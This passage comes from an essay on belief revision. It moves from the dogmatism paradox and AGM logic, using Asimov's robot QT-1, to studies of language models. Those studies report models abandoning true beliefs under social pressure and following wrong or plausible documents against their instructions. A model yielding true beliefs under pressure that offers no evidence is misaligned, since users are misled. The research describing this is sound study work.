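One of the repairs Yudkowsky considers builds on the economist Robin Hanson's reason for the leverage penalty, that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a great many others. An agent may then believe that it has great influence if its experiences are about as rare as such influence. Yudkowsky applies this to people alive today. If the future could hold 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, the prior probability of being among the few who affect all of it is around 10<sup>−68</sup>. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, and a glance around the room supplies far more. The repair lets the agent believe in large but ordinary influence, but it doesn't help with the googolplex, because no experience is rare enough.

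The agent could instead act on the stranger's offer without believing it. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, the probability that he is telling the truth rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex. With a googolplex of lives at stake, the expected number saved is a billion, so the agent pays. Its behaviour now depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the number he names. But it pays while remaining practically certain that he is lying, and Yudkowsky admits that he finds the reasoning suspicious. The agent's state of mind is also odder than that of the electrician who treats a dead cable as live, because she could change her opinion by testing the cable.

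If Yudkowsky saw the hole in the sky, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong. A well-calibrated agent should almost never see strong evidence for something it considered absurdly improbable. If it gives a claim a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> and then meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10<sup>10</sup>, it should recheck both the evidence and the argument behind the original probability, rather than simply update to 10<sup>−90</sup>. Sensible people do this, but it is not Bayes' rule, and Yudkowsky concedes that he has not fully specified it.

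The agent also cannot allow for such mistakes in advance. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the stranger's story should have a prior of one in a trillion, the story's overall prior would be at least 10<sup>−14</sup>, and the agent would have to pay before it had seen anything. So it must refuse to revise its prior when someone merely asks it to imagine the hole in the sky, but revise it when the hole appears. Yudkowsky accepts that this is incoherent, but defends it by arguing that an agent with limited computing power cannot foresee everything its assumptions imply.

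A different approach leaves the priors alone and limits how much the agent can value any outcome, however many lives it involves. The agent then no longer needs a tiny prior to resist a huge promise. However, near the limit, it places almost no extra value on saving a billion more people. That seems a smaller fault than being unable to recognise a correct theory of dark energy, at least in an agent whose main job is to find things out.

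Yudkowsky also warns that one can become a Muggle with a far less extreme prior. A person may accept odds of a million to one against a claim without question, then doubt every piece of evidence that could overcome those odds because deluded people also think they have good evidence. An old philosophical puzzle seems to show that a reasonable agent should treat evidence against anything it knows in this way.

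### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke presented the puzzle in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the following year. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the steps that Kripke finally printed in 2011. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. If someone knows *p*, knows that *p* entails *q*, and concludes *q* on that basis, then she knows *q*.
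2. If *p* is true, any evidence against *p* is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. She knows *p*, and she knows step 2.
4. So she knows that any evidence against *p* is misleading.
5. If she knows that a certain kind of action leads to a result that she wishes above all else to avoid, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
6. Accepting evidence against *p* would lead her to lose a true belief or gain a false one. If she wishes above all else to avoid that, she should resolve not to let any evidence against *p* influence her.

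The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* applies the argument to a parked car. I know that my car is in the car park. My reliable colleague Doug then tells me he saw a car just like it being towed away. If my car is in the car park, his report is misleading, so I conclude I can ignore it. I can dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the sight of the empty space where I left the car, in the same way.

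Harman replied that new evidence can change what I know. Before Doug speaks, I know that any evidence against my belief that the car is there would be misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know where the car is, and then I no longer know that his report is misleading. For example, suppose I am 95 per cent sure that the car is there, or odds of 19 to 1, and Doug's report is 50 times more probable if someone has towed it. After his report, the odds fall to 19 to 50, a probability of about 28 per cent. The probability that his report is misleading also falls from 95 to 28 per cent, because it is misleading only if the car is still there.

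This reply works only if I had given some probability to the car being gone. If knowing something meant giving it a probability of 1, Doug's report could not lower that probability, and the dogmatist would be right about any evidence I had thought possible.

Kripke objected that Harman had explained only why I should listen to evidence once I have it. Kripke was asking about a resolution made in advance, and why I shouldn't avoid Doug, or take a pill that would stop me from changing my mind, while I still know where my car is. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, answers with the example of someone who has read in the *Times* that Arsenal beat Chelsea. A different result in the *Guardian* would undermine her belief, so the dogmatist tells her not to read it. But if she believes the *Times*, she also expects the *Guardian* to report an Arsenal win, so she has no reason to avoid it.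 Suppose instead that she can believe Arsenal won while thinking that the *Guardian* might contradict the *Times*. She should then ask whether, if it did, she would be better off not reading it. On that supposition she can no longer take the win for granted, so she has no reason to think that not reading it would be better.

Harman's reply also doesn't cover evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose I know that a coin is fair, and give only a one-in-a-million chance that it is two-headed. Seven heads in a row multiply the odds that it is two-headed by 128, which raises the probability to about 1 in 7,800. I still know that the coin is fair, so it seems I may dismiss the seven heads as a fluke. But 20 heads in a row would multiply the odds by about a million, making the coin about as likely to be two-headed as not. If an agent dismisses each short run and goes back to one in a million,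 its weak evidence never adds up to strong evidence, and it will keep believing that the coin is fair however many heads it sees.

The philosopher Rachel Fraser also warns that an agent may discard data that conflict with its belief and then become more confident because the remaining data agree. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with tiny droplets, he discounted some results that fell far from the plausible range. He won a Nobel Prize in 1923, and in 1978 a historian found in his notebooks how much contrary data he had left out. Every experimenter has to discard some bad readings, but if an agent uses a belief to choose which readings to keep, their agreement with that belief is not further evidence for it.

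*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* accepts Kripke's conclusion that someone who knows *p* and cares only about avoiding error should ignore evidence against *p*. In the same way, a sick person should drink from a cup that contains a cure, whether or not she knows what is in it. This may be correct, but an agent cannot use it as advice, because an agent that only thinks it knows something, as QT-1 did about who had made it, would follow it too.

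An agent can reasonably resolve to ignore evidence when it has grounds to distrust its own future judgement. Salow's argument applies only to someone who expects to handle the evidence rationally. A person who knows that she gives in to skilled salesmen may decide before going out that she will buy nothing, whatever they tell her. Similarly, an agent that often meets people who want to mislead it has some reason to protect a few of its beliefs in advance, though it then has to decide which ones.

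### Hinges and webs

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the certainty of some beliefs does not depend on evidence. He compared them to hinges, which have to stay still for a door to turn. People do not arrive at the belief "I have hands", for example, by weighing evidence, and someone who seriously doubted it could not trust their eyes to settle any other question either. On this view, hinges help to determine what counts as evidence. In Bayesian terms, a hinge has a probability of 1, and the agent also relies on it to decide how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis.

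Quine extended Duhem's argument even to mathematics and logic, and thought that no belief is immune to revision. He described our beliefs as a web. Those near the edge have few connections, so if someone tells me that a friend has moved out of Germany, I change only one belief. Beliefs near the centre support many others. I could give up the belief that the Earth is round, but I would also have to find new explanations for time zones, navigation and astronomy. We keep central beliefs because almost any other revision requires fewer changes.

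A belief can be certain without being central. I may be quite sure what I had for breakfast, though hardly anything else I believe depends on it. QT-1's axiom is of this sort, although QT-1 treats it as a hinge and uses it to decide that books and demonstrations prove nothing. Without the axiom, the robot would lose its creed but could still read its dials, repair its machines and steer its beams. Its trust in the dials is a much better candidate for a hinge, since without that trust it could find out nothing about the station. Wittgenstein's account explains why an agent cannot question everything at once, but any dogmatist can claim that a favourite belief is a hinge. Quine's picture is safer for a machine, because a belief is protected only according to how much else it supports, and can still be given up.

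### Do language models have core beliefs?

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that language models protect from revision in this way. They define a core belief as one whose revision would force changes in many other beliefs and inferences. They reasoned that an agent should keep a core belief even when it cannot answer an argument against that belief, at least if the argument contains no evidence about the belief.

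They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They considered the arithmetic proposition the most fundamental and the one about Madrid the least. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

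In each conversation a researcher stated the opposite of one proposition. After the model rejected this claim, the researcher put pressure on it without offering any evidence for the claim. The pressure included appeals to friendship and trust, general scepticism about whether a model can know anything, use of the model's earlier concessions, and criticism of its way of arguing. The researchers counted a surrender if the model endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it merely expressed less confidence or discussed the claim as a hypothesis.

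Sokol and colleagues found a way to make every model give up the proposition. The October 2025 models usually gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough. Several of the newer models resisted such appeals, and some would fail at the task rather than give up the proposition. They gave way later, after they conceded that their confidence came only from training data and then applied that concession to the particular fact. The models held out only as long as they had a rebuttal. None kept its belief while admitting that it could not answer the argument.

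That option would have been rational. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one that the Earth is round, and then meets an argument for a flat Earth in which it can find no flaw. It would always meet such an argument if the Earth were flat, and would meet one a tenth of the time if the Earth were round, because clever people can argue for almost anything. The argument therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10, and the odds are still 100,000 to one that the Earth is round. The general sceptical point in the study, that a model trained on false data would repeat falsehoods, is true but deserved even less weight, because anyone could make it just as easily whether the Earth were round or flat. A model that resisted for this reason would not be dogmatic, because three independent pieces of real evidence for a flat Earth, each with a ratio of 100, would bring odds of a million to one down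 to even.

The study shows that surrender is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers tested each model on each proposition five times and recorded a surrender if it happened in any run, so a model that surrendered once counts the same as one that surrendered every time. Experiments on sycophancy are a better source of rates. The published results also do not separate models that endorsed the falsehood from models that suspended judgement, although saying that 2 + 2 = 5 is a much worse failure than declining to answer. Finally, the paper gives two accounts of the procedure, one in which a conversation stops at the first surrender and one in which it always runs for 20 turns, which makes it hard to tell how often a model recovered.

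The study also included no unimportant beliefs for comparison. A model may hold the five propositions far more firmly than a belief about a minor football result, and still abandon them under enough pressure. No people took part, so nobody knows how many would hold out against the same script. The researchers conclude only that the results count against calling these five beliefs core under the conditions of the test.

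It is also uncertain whether any model changed its belief. The researchers told the models not to accept the claim merely as a supposition and excluded answers framed as hypothetical, but a model may play along without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted a flat Earth, it described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon and a sun that circles overhead. A model could draw these inferences whether it believed the claim or was writing fiction. Sokol and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal representations when it accepts the claim, to see whether its representation of the Earth's shape changes along with its answer.

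## Logics that let an agent refuse new information

When GPT-4o accepted a flat Earth, it also had to change how it explained ships and the Sun. Since the 1980s, logicians and computer scientists have studied which beliefs an agent should drop when it accepts information that contradicts them. Most of their theories don't use probabilities, so an agent believes a sentence, disbelieves it or has no opinion. The best-known theory requires the agent to believe whatever anyone tells it, and a lot of later work has tried to remove that requirement.

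### The AGM theory

The AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, *K*, which contains every sentence that follows logically from the others in it. Nobody can work out all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that *K* is what the agent is committed to believing. *K* can change in three ways:

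- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other beliefs that *p* no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two. To come to believe *p*, an agent first stops believing that *p* is false, and then adds *p*:

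$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The robot QT-1 believes the axiom "no being creates its superior" and also believes "QT-1 is superior to humans". Powell then tells it "humans built QT-1". If building counts as creating, the robot's two beliefs imply that Powell's claim is false, so it must drop at least one of them before it can add the claim. If it keeps the axiom, it will conclude that it is not superior to humans. If it keeps the belief that it is superior, it will conclude that some being has created its superior. If it has no preference, the theory requires it to keep only what the two options have in common, so it loses both beliefs.

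Gärdenfors proposed that agents make this choice by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, which gives a precise form to Quine's web. Laws of nature are usually more entrenched than single facts because they explain more. By that standard, QT-1 should keep its axiom, which has the form of a law, and give up its belief in its own superiority. A belief cannot be more entrenched than its consequences, since an agent that gives up a consequence cannot consistently keep the belief. In the standard theory, only truths of logic have the highest degree of entrenchment, so an agent can give up anything else.

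Without such an ordering, the AGM rules for revision allow an agent to discard all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts one of them. For example, QT-1 could forget how to read its dials when it learns who built it, and still satisfy the rules.

Belief sets also don't record the reasons for a belief. Many theories therefore use a belief base, which lists only the beliefs an agent holds without deriving them from others. QT-1's base contains the axiom and the belief that it is superior to humans, from which it derives that humans did not build it. A second robot could have the same base plus a separate entry, "humans did not build QT-1". The two robots would have the same belief set. But if both learned that QT-1 is not superior to humans, QT-1 would lose its only reason for denying that humans built it and would no longer have an opinion, while the second robot would still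 deny it.

### The success postulate

The requirement that an agent always accept new information is the success postulate:

$$p \in K * p$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success postulate the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision. It would have required QT-1 to believe Powell at once, which would have been the right result. But if Donovan had then said sarcastically that no human could have built such a robot, QT-1 would have had to change its mind again, and its final belief would have depended only on who spoke last. The postulate applies even to contradictions. Since every sentence follows from a contradiction, an agent that accepted one would be committed to believing everything.

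One can defend the postulate by defining the new information as the fact that someone made a claim. When Powell tells QT-1 that humans built it, QT-1 learns that Powell said so, and it can accept this without giving up any belief. The postulate is then harmless, but the theory no longer covers how QT-1 decides whether to believe Powell. A theory that covers that decision needs a rule for rejecting some of what people say. Logicians call such theories non-prioritized because they don't automatically give new information priority over old.

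### Refusing all or part of a report

Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, protects a set of core beliefs, which are core only because the theory makes them immune to revision, whether or not anything else depends on them. The agent accepts a claim if the claim is consistent with the core beliefs it actually holds, and then drops any other beliefs that conflict with it. If QT-1 protects only its axiom, it must accept that humans built it, because the axiom alone does not rule this out, and it must give up the belief that it is superior to them. It can refuse the claim only if it protects that belief as well as the axiom.

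Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, start instead from a set *C* of credible sentences:

$$K \circ p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a sentence is credible, the agent revises its beliefs by it as in AGM. Otherwise, it leaves its beliefs unchanged. Hansson and colleagues suggest several conditions on *C*, the set of credible sentences. Anything that follows from a credible sentence should be credible, at least one of *p* and *q* should be credible if "*p* or *q*" is, and no contradiction should be credible. Two sentences can each be credible even if their conjunction is not. For example, an agent might be willing to believe either of two incompatible reports, but not both.

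An agent that follows this rule may refuse more than it needs to. Hansson and colleagues imagine someone who finds it incredible that a dinosaur is alive in Australia, but has no opinion on whether a tree there belongs to a species from the dinosaurs' time. If a speaker reports both, she refuses the whole statement and still has no opinion about the tree. One of the AGM postulates would require her to accept the claim about the tree, and Hansson and colleagues weaken it to allow her refusal. Her refusal can be reasonable, because a speaker who reports a living dinosaur gives her reason to doubt what he says about trees.

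Selective revision, which Eduardo Fermé and Sven Ove Hansson developed in the late 1990s, would let her accept the tree. A function *f* reduces the incoming sentence to a part the agent is willing to believe, and the agent revises by that part:

$$K \circ p = K * f(p)$$

Powell's claim could mean that humans made QT-1's parts and put them together. A selective QT-1 might accept only that humans put the parts together. If it does not count assembly as creation, it keeps both of its beliefs. This is close to what the robot in Asimov's story says after it has watched the men assemble another robot. The theory doesn't determine which part of a claim an agent should accept. If *f* always returns the whole claim, the result is AGM revision, and if *f* always returns a truth of logic, the agent never learns anything.

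An agent can also stop disbelieving a claim without starting to believe it. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, divide claims into three grades. The agent accepts the most credible claims and ignores incredible ones. For claims in between, it performs only the first half of the Levi identity, contracting by the claim's negation. In that case, QT-1 would give up its belief in its own superiority, stop believing that humans had not built it, and wait for more evidence. This seems more sensible than accepting or ignoring a report that is surprising but not absurd.

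### Accepting a claim together with its explanation

People who make surprising claims often give reasons for them. In 2002, Marcelo Falappa, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Guillermo Simari published a rule for revising beliefs when a claim arrives with an explanation. Falappa and Simari (1998), in *Construction of revisions by explanations*, had already worked on the idea. Falappa, García and Simari, in *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, restate the 2002 rule for agents whose beliefs are facts and if-then rules. It works as follows:

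1. The speaker offers a set of sentences, *E*. It contains the claim and the sentences that support it.
2. The agent adds all of *E* to its belief base, *B*, even if the result is inconsistent.
3. The agent finds every kernel, which is a group of sentences that contradict one another but would be consistent without any one of them.
4. An incision function, σ, picks at least one sentence from each kernel. It may pick old sentences or new ones.
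5. The agent deletes the sentences that σ picked.

$$B \circ E = (B \cup E) \setminus \sigma(\text{kernels of } B \cup E)$$

Suppose Powell supports "humans built QT-1" with two other sentences: "two humans put QT-1 together" and "whoever puts a robot together has built it". QT-1 adds all three to its axiom and its superiority, and finds two kernels:

- the axiom, its superiority, and "humans built QT-1";
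- the axiom, its superiority, "two humans put QT-1 together", and "whoever puts a robot together has built it".

If QT-1 gives up either the axiom or its belief in its own superiority, it breaks both kernels and can keep everything Powell said. To keep both beliefs, it must delete the claim to break the first kernel and one of Powell's supporting sentences to break the second. It can delete either the sentence that the men put it together or the sentence that putting a robot together amounts to building it.

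QT-1 therefore doesn't have to accept the claim, but it does have to take a position on the reasons given in the explanation. This would have helped Powell, who could have shown QT-1 where the parts came from if he had known before his demonstration that the robot would not count assembly as building.

A speaker can also choose an explanation that counts against a particular belief. Suppose Powell adds that Donovan once built a calculating machine superior to himself. This sentence contradicts the axiom, so the two form a third kernel by themselves. QT-1 can now restore consistency by deleting the axiom alone. To keep both of its old beliefs, it would have to delete three of Powell's sentences.

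The number of deletions does not determine which beliefs an agent should give up, because one old belief may matter more to it than three new ones. Any function that picks something from every kernel satisfies the definition. Falappa and colleagues give an example with several acceptable choices. In some of them the agent gives up an old rule, and in another it gives up part of the new explanation. The agent still needs an ordering, such as entrenchment, to decide between them.

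Falappa and colleagues also aim to keep a deleted belief by weakening it to a defeasible rule, one that holds unless something counts against it. An agent that believed all metals were solid before it learned about mercury could still believe that metals are usually solid. Their agents use such rules to build arguments, and an argument stands unless a preferred counterargument defeats it. For example, a printing agent has a reason to use the inkjet printer for any file, but when the user asks for high quality, it has a more specific reason to use the laser printer, so it chooses the laser. If QT-1 gave up its axiom, it could keep the rule that beings do not usually create their superiors. It would then have a reason to doubt a rumour that a simple machine had designed a better one, but would drop the doubt if it learned how the machine had done so.

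The word "explanation" means less here than it does in ordinary speech. Rago (2024) describes the 2002 rule as using deductive explanations, in which the supporting sentences logically imply the claim. "Powell never lies, and he says that humans built QT-1" would then support the claim, though it doesn't explain how they did it. Páez (2009), in *Artificial explanations*, argues more broadly that the notion of explanation in two other theories in the field fits neither the philosophical tradition nor what scientists do.

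People may also respond to good explanations differently from the agents in these theories, which try to give up as little of what they believe as they can. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* found that people tend to give up more than consistency requires, guided by the explanation they have heard. If a person in QT-1's position understood how engineers design machines that think faster than they do, she might well drop both the axiom and her idea of what makes one being superior to another.

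The table shows how QT-1 responds to "humans built QT-1" under each rule:

| Rule | Response to the claim | Old belief it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AGM, axiom more entrenched | Accepts it | Its superiority |
| AGM, superiority more entrenched | Accepts it | The axiom |
| Screened, only the axiom protected | Accepts it | Its superiority |
| Screened, both beliefs protected | Refuses it | Neither |
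| Credibility-limited, claim not credible | Refuses it | Neither |
| Three grades, claim in the middle, axiom more entrenched | Suspends judgement | Its superiority |
| Selective | Accepts only that humans put it together | Neither |
| Explanation-based, axiom deleted | Accepts it with its explanation | The axiom |
| Explanation-based, claim and a supporting sentence deleted | Refuses it | Neither |

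### Ranks instead of probabilities

None of these rules takes account of how strong the evidence is. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, which he introduced in the 1980s, do so while keeping the idea that an agent simply believes some things and not others. They give each possible situation a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, which measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. At least one situation has rank 0. The rank of a sentence, κ(*p*), is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true, and the agent believes *p* if

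$$\kappa(\neg p) > 0$$

Ranks behave roughly like powers of ten. If a rank of *n* stands for a probability of about 10<sup>−*n*</sup>, then multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio of 100 corresponds to shifting ranks by two. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, QT-1 gave the engineers' story odds of 1 to 1,000, and two independent reports each had a likelihood ratio of 100. Suppose that giving up its superiority costs the robot three ranks and giving up the axiom costs four. These are the three situations that matter:

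| Situation | At first | After one report | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans did not build QT-1, and both old beliefs are true | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Humans built QT-1, and it is not superior | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Humans built QT-1, and the axiom is false | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Each report lowers by two the ranks of the situations in which humans built QT-1, relative to the situation in which they did not. After the second report, all the ranks go up by one so that the lowest is 0 again. QT-1 still disbelieves Powell after one report, but after two it believes him and stops believing that it is superior. It then has the same beliefs as an AGM agent with the more entrenched axiom, but only once it has enough evidence.

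An agent that follows credibility-limited revision with a fixed credible set cannot build up evidence in this way. When it refuses a report, its beliefs don't change, so twenty refused reports have no more effect than one. Improvement operators, which Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez proposed in 2008, solve this problem without numbers. With these operators, a report can make a claim more plausible to the agent without making the agent believe it, and a later report may then be enough to make the agent believe it.

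Ranks also let an agent give up what it has learned. An agent that learns *p* by applying Bayes' rule directly gives *p* a probability of 1, which later updates cannot lower. With ranks, an agent can believe *p* without reservation and still give it up, if the rank of not-*p* is finite. A protected core belief is one whose negation has an infinite rank, which no finite amount of evidence can reduce.

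If an agent that uses ranks believes two claims, it always believes that both are true. An agent that uses probabilities, and believes whatever is more than 95 per cent probable, may not. Two claims can each have a probability of 96 per cent while the probability that both are true is only 94 per cent, so the agent would believe each claim but not the two together.

The disadvantage of ranks is that small doubts never add up. Suppose an explanation has 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct. The probability that all of them are correct is only about 37 per cent. But if each step has a rank of 3 for being wrong, the rank for at least one being wrong is also 3, and the agent believes the whole explanation as firmly as it believes any single step. Probabilities are therefore better for judging long and complicated explanations.

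### Where the credible sentences come from

Credibility-limited revision depends almost entirely on which sentences count as credible, and its basic definition allows any set of them. A physicist who refuses to believe in a perpetual motion machine and a robot that refuses to believe in its makers may both be following the rule. A critic can reasonably object that the theory takes the set of credible sentences as given, when an agent needs to know which sentences belong in it.

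Hansson and colleagues partly answer this by showing where such a set could come from. They drop the requirement that only truths of logic have the highest entrenchment. An agent then refuses a sentence exactly when its negation has the highest entrenchment. They also prove that this is equivalent to a model in which concentric spheres of possible situations surround the agent's present beliefs, with the nearest situations the most plausible. The agent accepts a claim by moving to the closest situations in which it is true, but refuses a claim that is true only outside the largest sphere. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) also derives refusals from the agent's own ordering of situations. If the ordering picks out no best situation in which a claim is true, the agent treats the claim as destabilising and ignores it.

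These results make the credible set less arbitrary, because the agent needs an ordering of its beliefs anyway to decide which to give up. But they leave open why QT-1 should entrench its axiom so deeply. By Gärdenfors's standard of usefulness, the axiom should rank well below the robot's trust in its dials, so QT-1 has ordered its beliefs badly, even if it revises them correctly.

The credible set can also change. *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, describes an agent that can refuse a claim that is not plausible enough. Each state of belief has its own set of credible situations, which must include every situation that fits what the agent believes. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) studies agents whose range of acceptable claims can change as they learn. QT-1 could then refuse the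 engineers' story on its first day and find it credible after watching them assemble a robot. However, QT-1 could also narrow the range each time somebody contradicted it, unless a further rule linked the changes to evidence.

*Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves that if a framework allows an agent to hold inconsistent beliefs, no credibility-limited rule can work for every state in it. Such a rule requires the agent either to accept a new claim or to keep its old beliefs, and to be consistent afterwards. If its old beliefs are inconsistent and somebody tells it a contradiction, both options leave it inconsistent.

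Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, object to starting from a set of beliefs and the logical relations between them. They argue that an agent's beliefs should also depend on the arguments that support them, and that new information can defeat an argument without contradicting its conclusion. For example, if QT-1 believes it is superior because it solved a puzzle faster than Donovan, and then learns that Donovan was asleep, it loses its reason for the belief but learns nothing that contradicts it. Explanation-based revision partly answers this objection because it takes in the reasons for a new claim and can keep some old beliefs as defeasible rules. All of these theories are harder to apply to a language model, which keeps no list of sentences or arguments. For the same reason, it is difficult to treat editing a model's weights as belief revision.

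Credible sets also don't depend on who is speaking. If "humans built QT-1" is incredible, it stays incredible whether it comes from a practical joker or twenty independent engineers. A theory could use sentences that name the speaker, such as "Powell says that humans built QT-1", and add beliefs about which speakers are reliable. QT-1 could then refuse the claim from Powell but accept it from a speaker it trusted.

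## How language models weigh a claim against what they already hold

Researchers test which claims a language model treats as credible by asking it a question, showing it a report that contradicts its answer, and asking again. Over thousands of trials, they can work out how much weight the model gives to its prior belief and to the report, and whether irrelevant factors affect either weight.

### Documents with altered answers

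Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *ClashEval*. They assembled 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answer in the document to varying degrees, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifting years by up to a century, and replacing names with versions ranging from a slight change ("Rob Greene" for "Bob Green") to a joke ("Blob Lawnface").

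The six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Llama 3, adopted an altered answer from a document less often the further it was from the truth. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o first answered 20 milligrams. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300, but switched when the document gave the correct dose of 30 or an incorrect dose of 45. Models also followed the document less often when they had been more confident in their first answer, as measured by the probabilities of its tokens. In the subject where confidence mattered most, a model was about 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document when its confidence was ten points higher.

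Bayes' rule requires both tendencies, but the models still followed wrong documents too often. When the model's first answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent. The models made the opposite error much less often. When the document was right and the model's first answer was wrong, both accepted the correction about 90 per cent of the time and kept their own answer about 4 per cent of the time.

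Wu and colleagues also tried a simple fix, which keeps whichever answer the model is more confident in, the one it gives with the document or the one it gives without it. After they adjusted for the different spread of the two sets of probabilities, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. Its rate of wrongly following the document fell by about two thirds, but its rate of wrongly keeping its own answer quadrupled. Some of this trade-off is probably unavoidable, because a rule that leads an agent to reject more false claims will usually lead it to reject more true ones too.

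These models are now old. A more basic limitation is that the study measures how far a claim is from the truth, not how low a probability the model assigns to it. A model that is badly wrong about a dose may assign a low probability to the correct one.

### Plausible and implausible contradictions

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) identified each model's beliefs by finding questions on which it endorsed one answer and rejected the alternative, however they phrased the question. For each question, they prepared a passage that supported the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that debris from an asteroid impact cut the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos, a passage that blames Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction, while one that blames a dance party is implausible.

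They then gave the models these passages with different instructions. In one task, the prompt told the model to ignore everything in front of it and answer from its own belief. In another, it told the model to use the passage and nothing else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the six models, where "correct" means that the model did what the instruction asked:

| Model and instruction | Passage agrees with the model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
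|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, own belief only | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own belief only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B, own belief only | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B, passage only | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study (December 2025), changed its answer in most cases after reading a plausible passage, even though it had been told to ignore the passage. Implausible passages had much less effect. All six models showed this pattern when the prompt asked for their own belief.

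The pattern was less regular when the task was to give the passage's answer. Qwen2.5-14B followed implausible passages much less reliably than plausible ones, while Mistral-7B followed them somewhat more reliably. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that matched its prior beliefs. When the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradictions did little harm and sometimes seemed to help. The effect of a low prior on a model's output therefore also depends on the task in the prompt.

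The low scores for plausible contradictions are easy to overinterpret. Sun and colleagues took these passages from collections of questions on which real sources disagree, so some may well be true. A model that accepted a contradiction broke its instructions, but its new answer may have been at least as good as its old one. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the implausible passages and helped to check them, so the label "implausible" reflects its judgement more than that of the model under test.

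The plausible contradictions became more persuasive when Sun and colleagues rewrote the passages to explain why the contradicting answer was right. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 25.7 to 4.1 per cent when it was supposed to rely on its own belief, and rose from 70.2 to 85.5 per cent when it was supposed to rely on the passage. Because the explanations made the passages longer, they also tested the original passage repeated to about the same length. Repetition helped models follow the passage about as well as an explanation did, but distracted them less when they were supposed to ignore it, so length cannot account for the whole effect of the explanations. The size of the repetition effect is still worrying, because a second copy of a passage adds no evidence.

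Models' beliefs can also interfere with how they mark other models' work. In one case, the marking instructions said the correct answer to whether people can treat a toothache at home was "yes". GPT-4o rejected a response that agreed, because it also recommended sandpaper and motor oil, as the source passage had. Most people would object to that advice too, but GPT-4o's task was only to check whether the response matched the given answer.

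### A formula for the weight of the prior

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probability a model gave each claim before it saw any evidence. They ran over ten million trials on twelve openly available models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The trials covered arithmetic, word problems, systems of equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics.

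One of their examples is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which makes 127. Suppose that a calculator reports 137. The model has some probability for 137 before it sees the report, and some probability for 127. Kawada and Kellis propose that the following formula relates the model's preference between two such answers before and after the report:

$$\log\frac{p(v \mid e)}{p(y \mid e)} = w \times \log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \phi$$

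Here *v* is the answer in the report *e*, *y* is a rival answer, and *q* and *p* are the model's probabilities before and after the report. The logarithms are natural. The prior weight *w* determines how much of the earlier preference carries over, and φ is how far the report itself pushes the model towards *v*.

Bayes' rule is the special case in which *w* is 1 and φ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a Bayesian, φ depends on how often the source is right and how likely it would be to make this particular error, as with Laplace's tickets. If *w* is less than 1, the model gives its earlier opinion less weight merely because a report has arrived, and this is separate from the effect of the report's evidence, φ.

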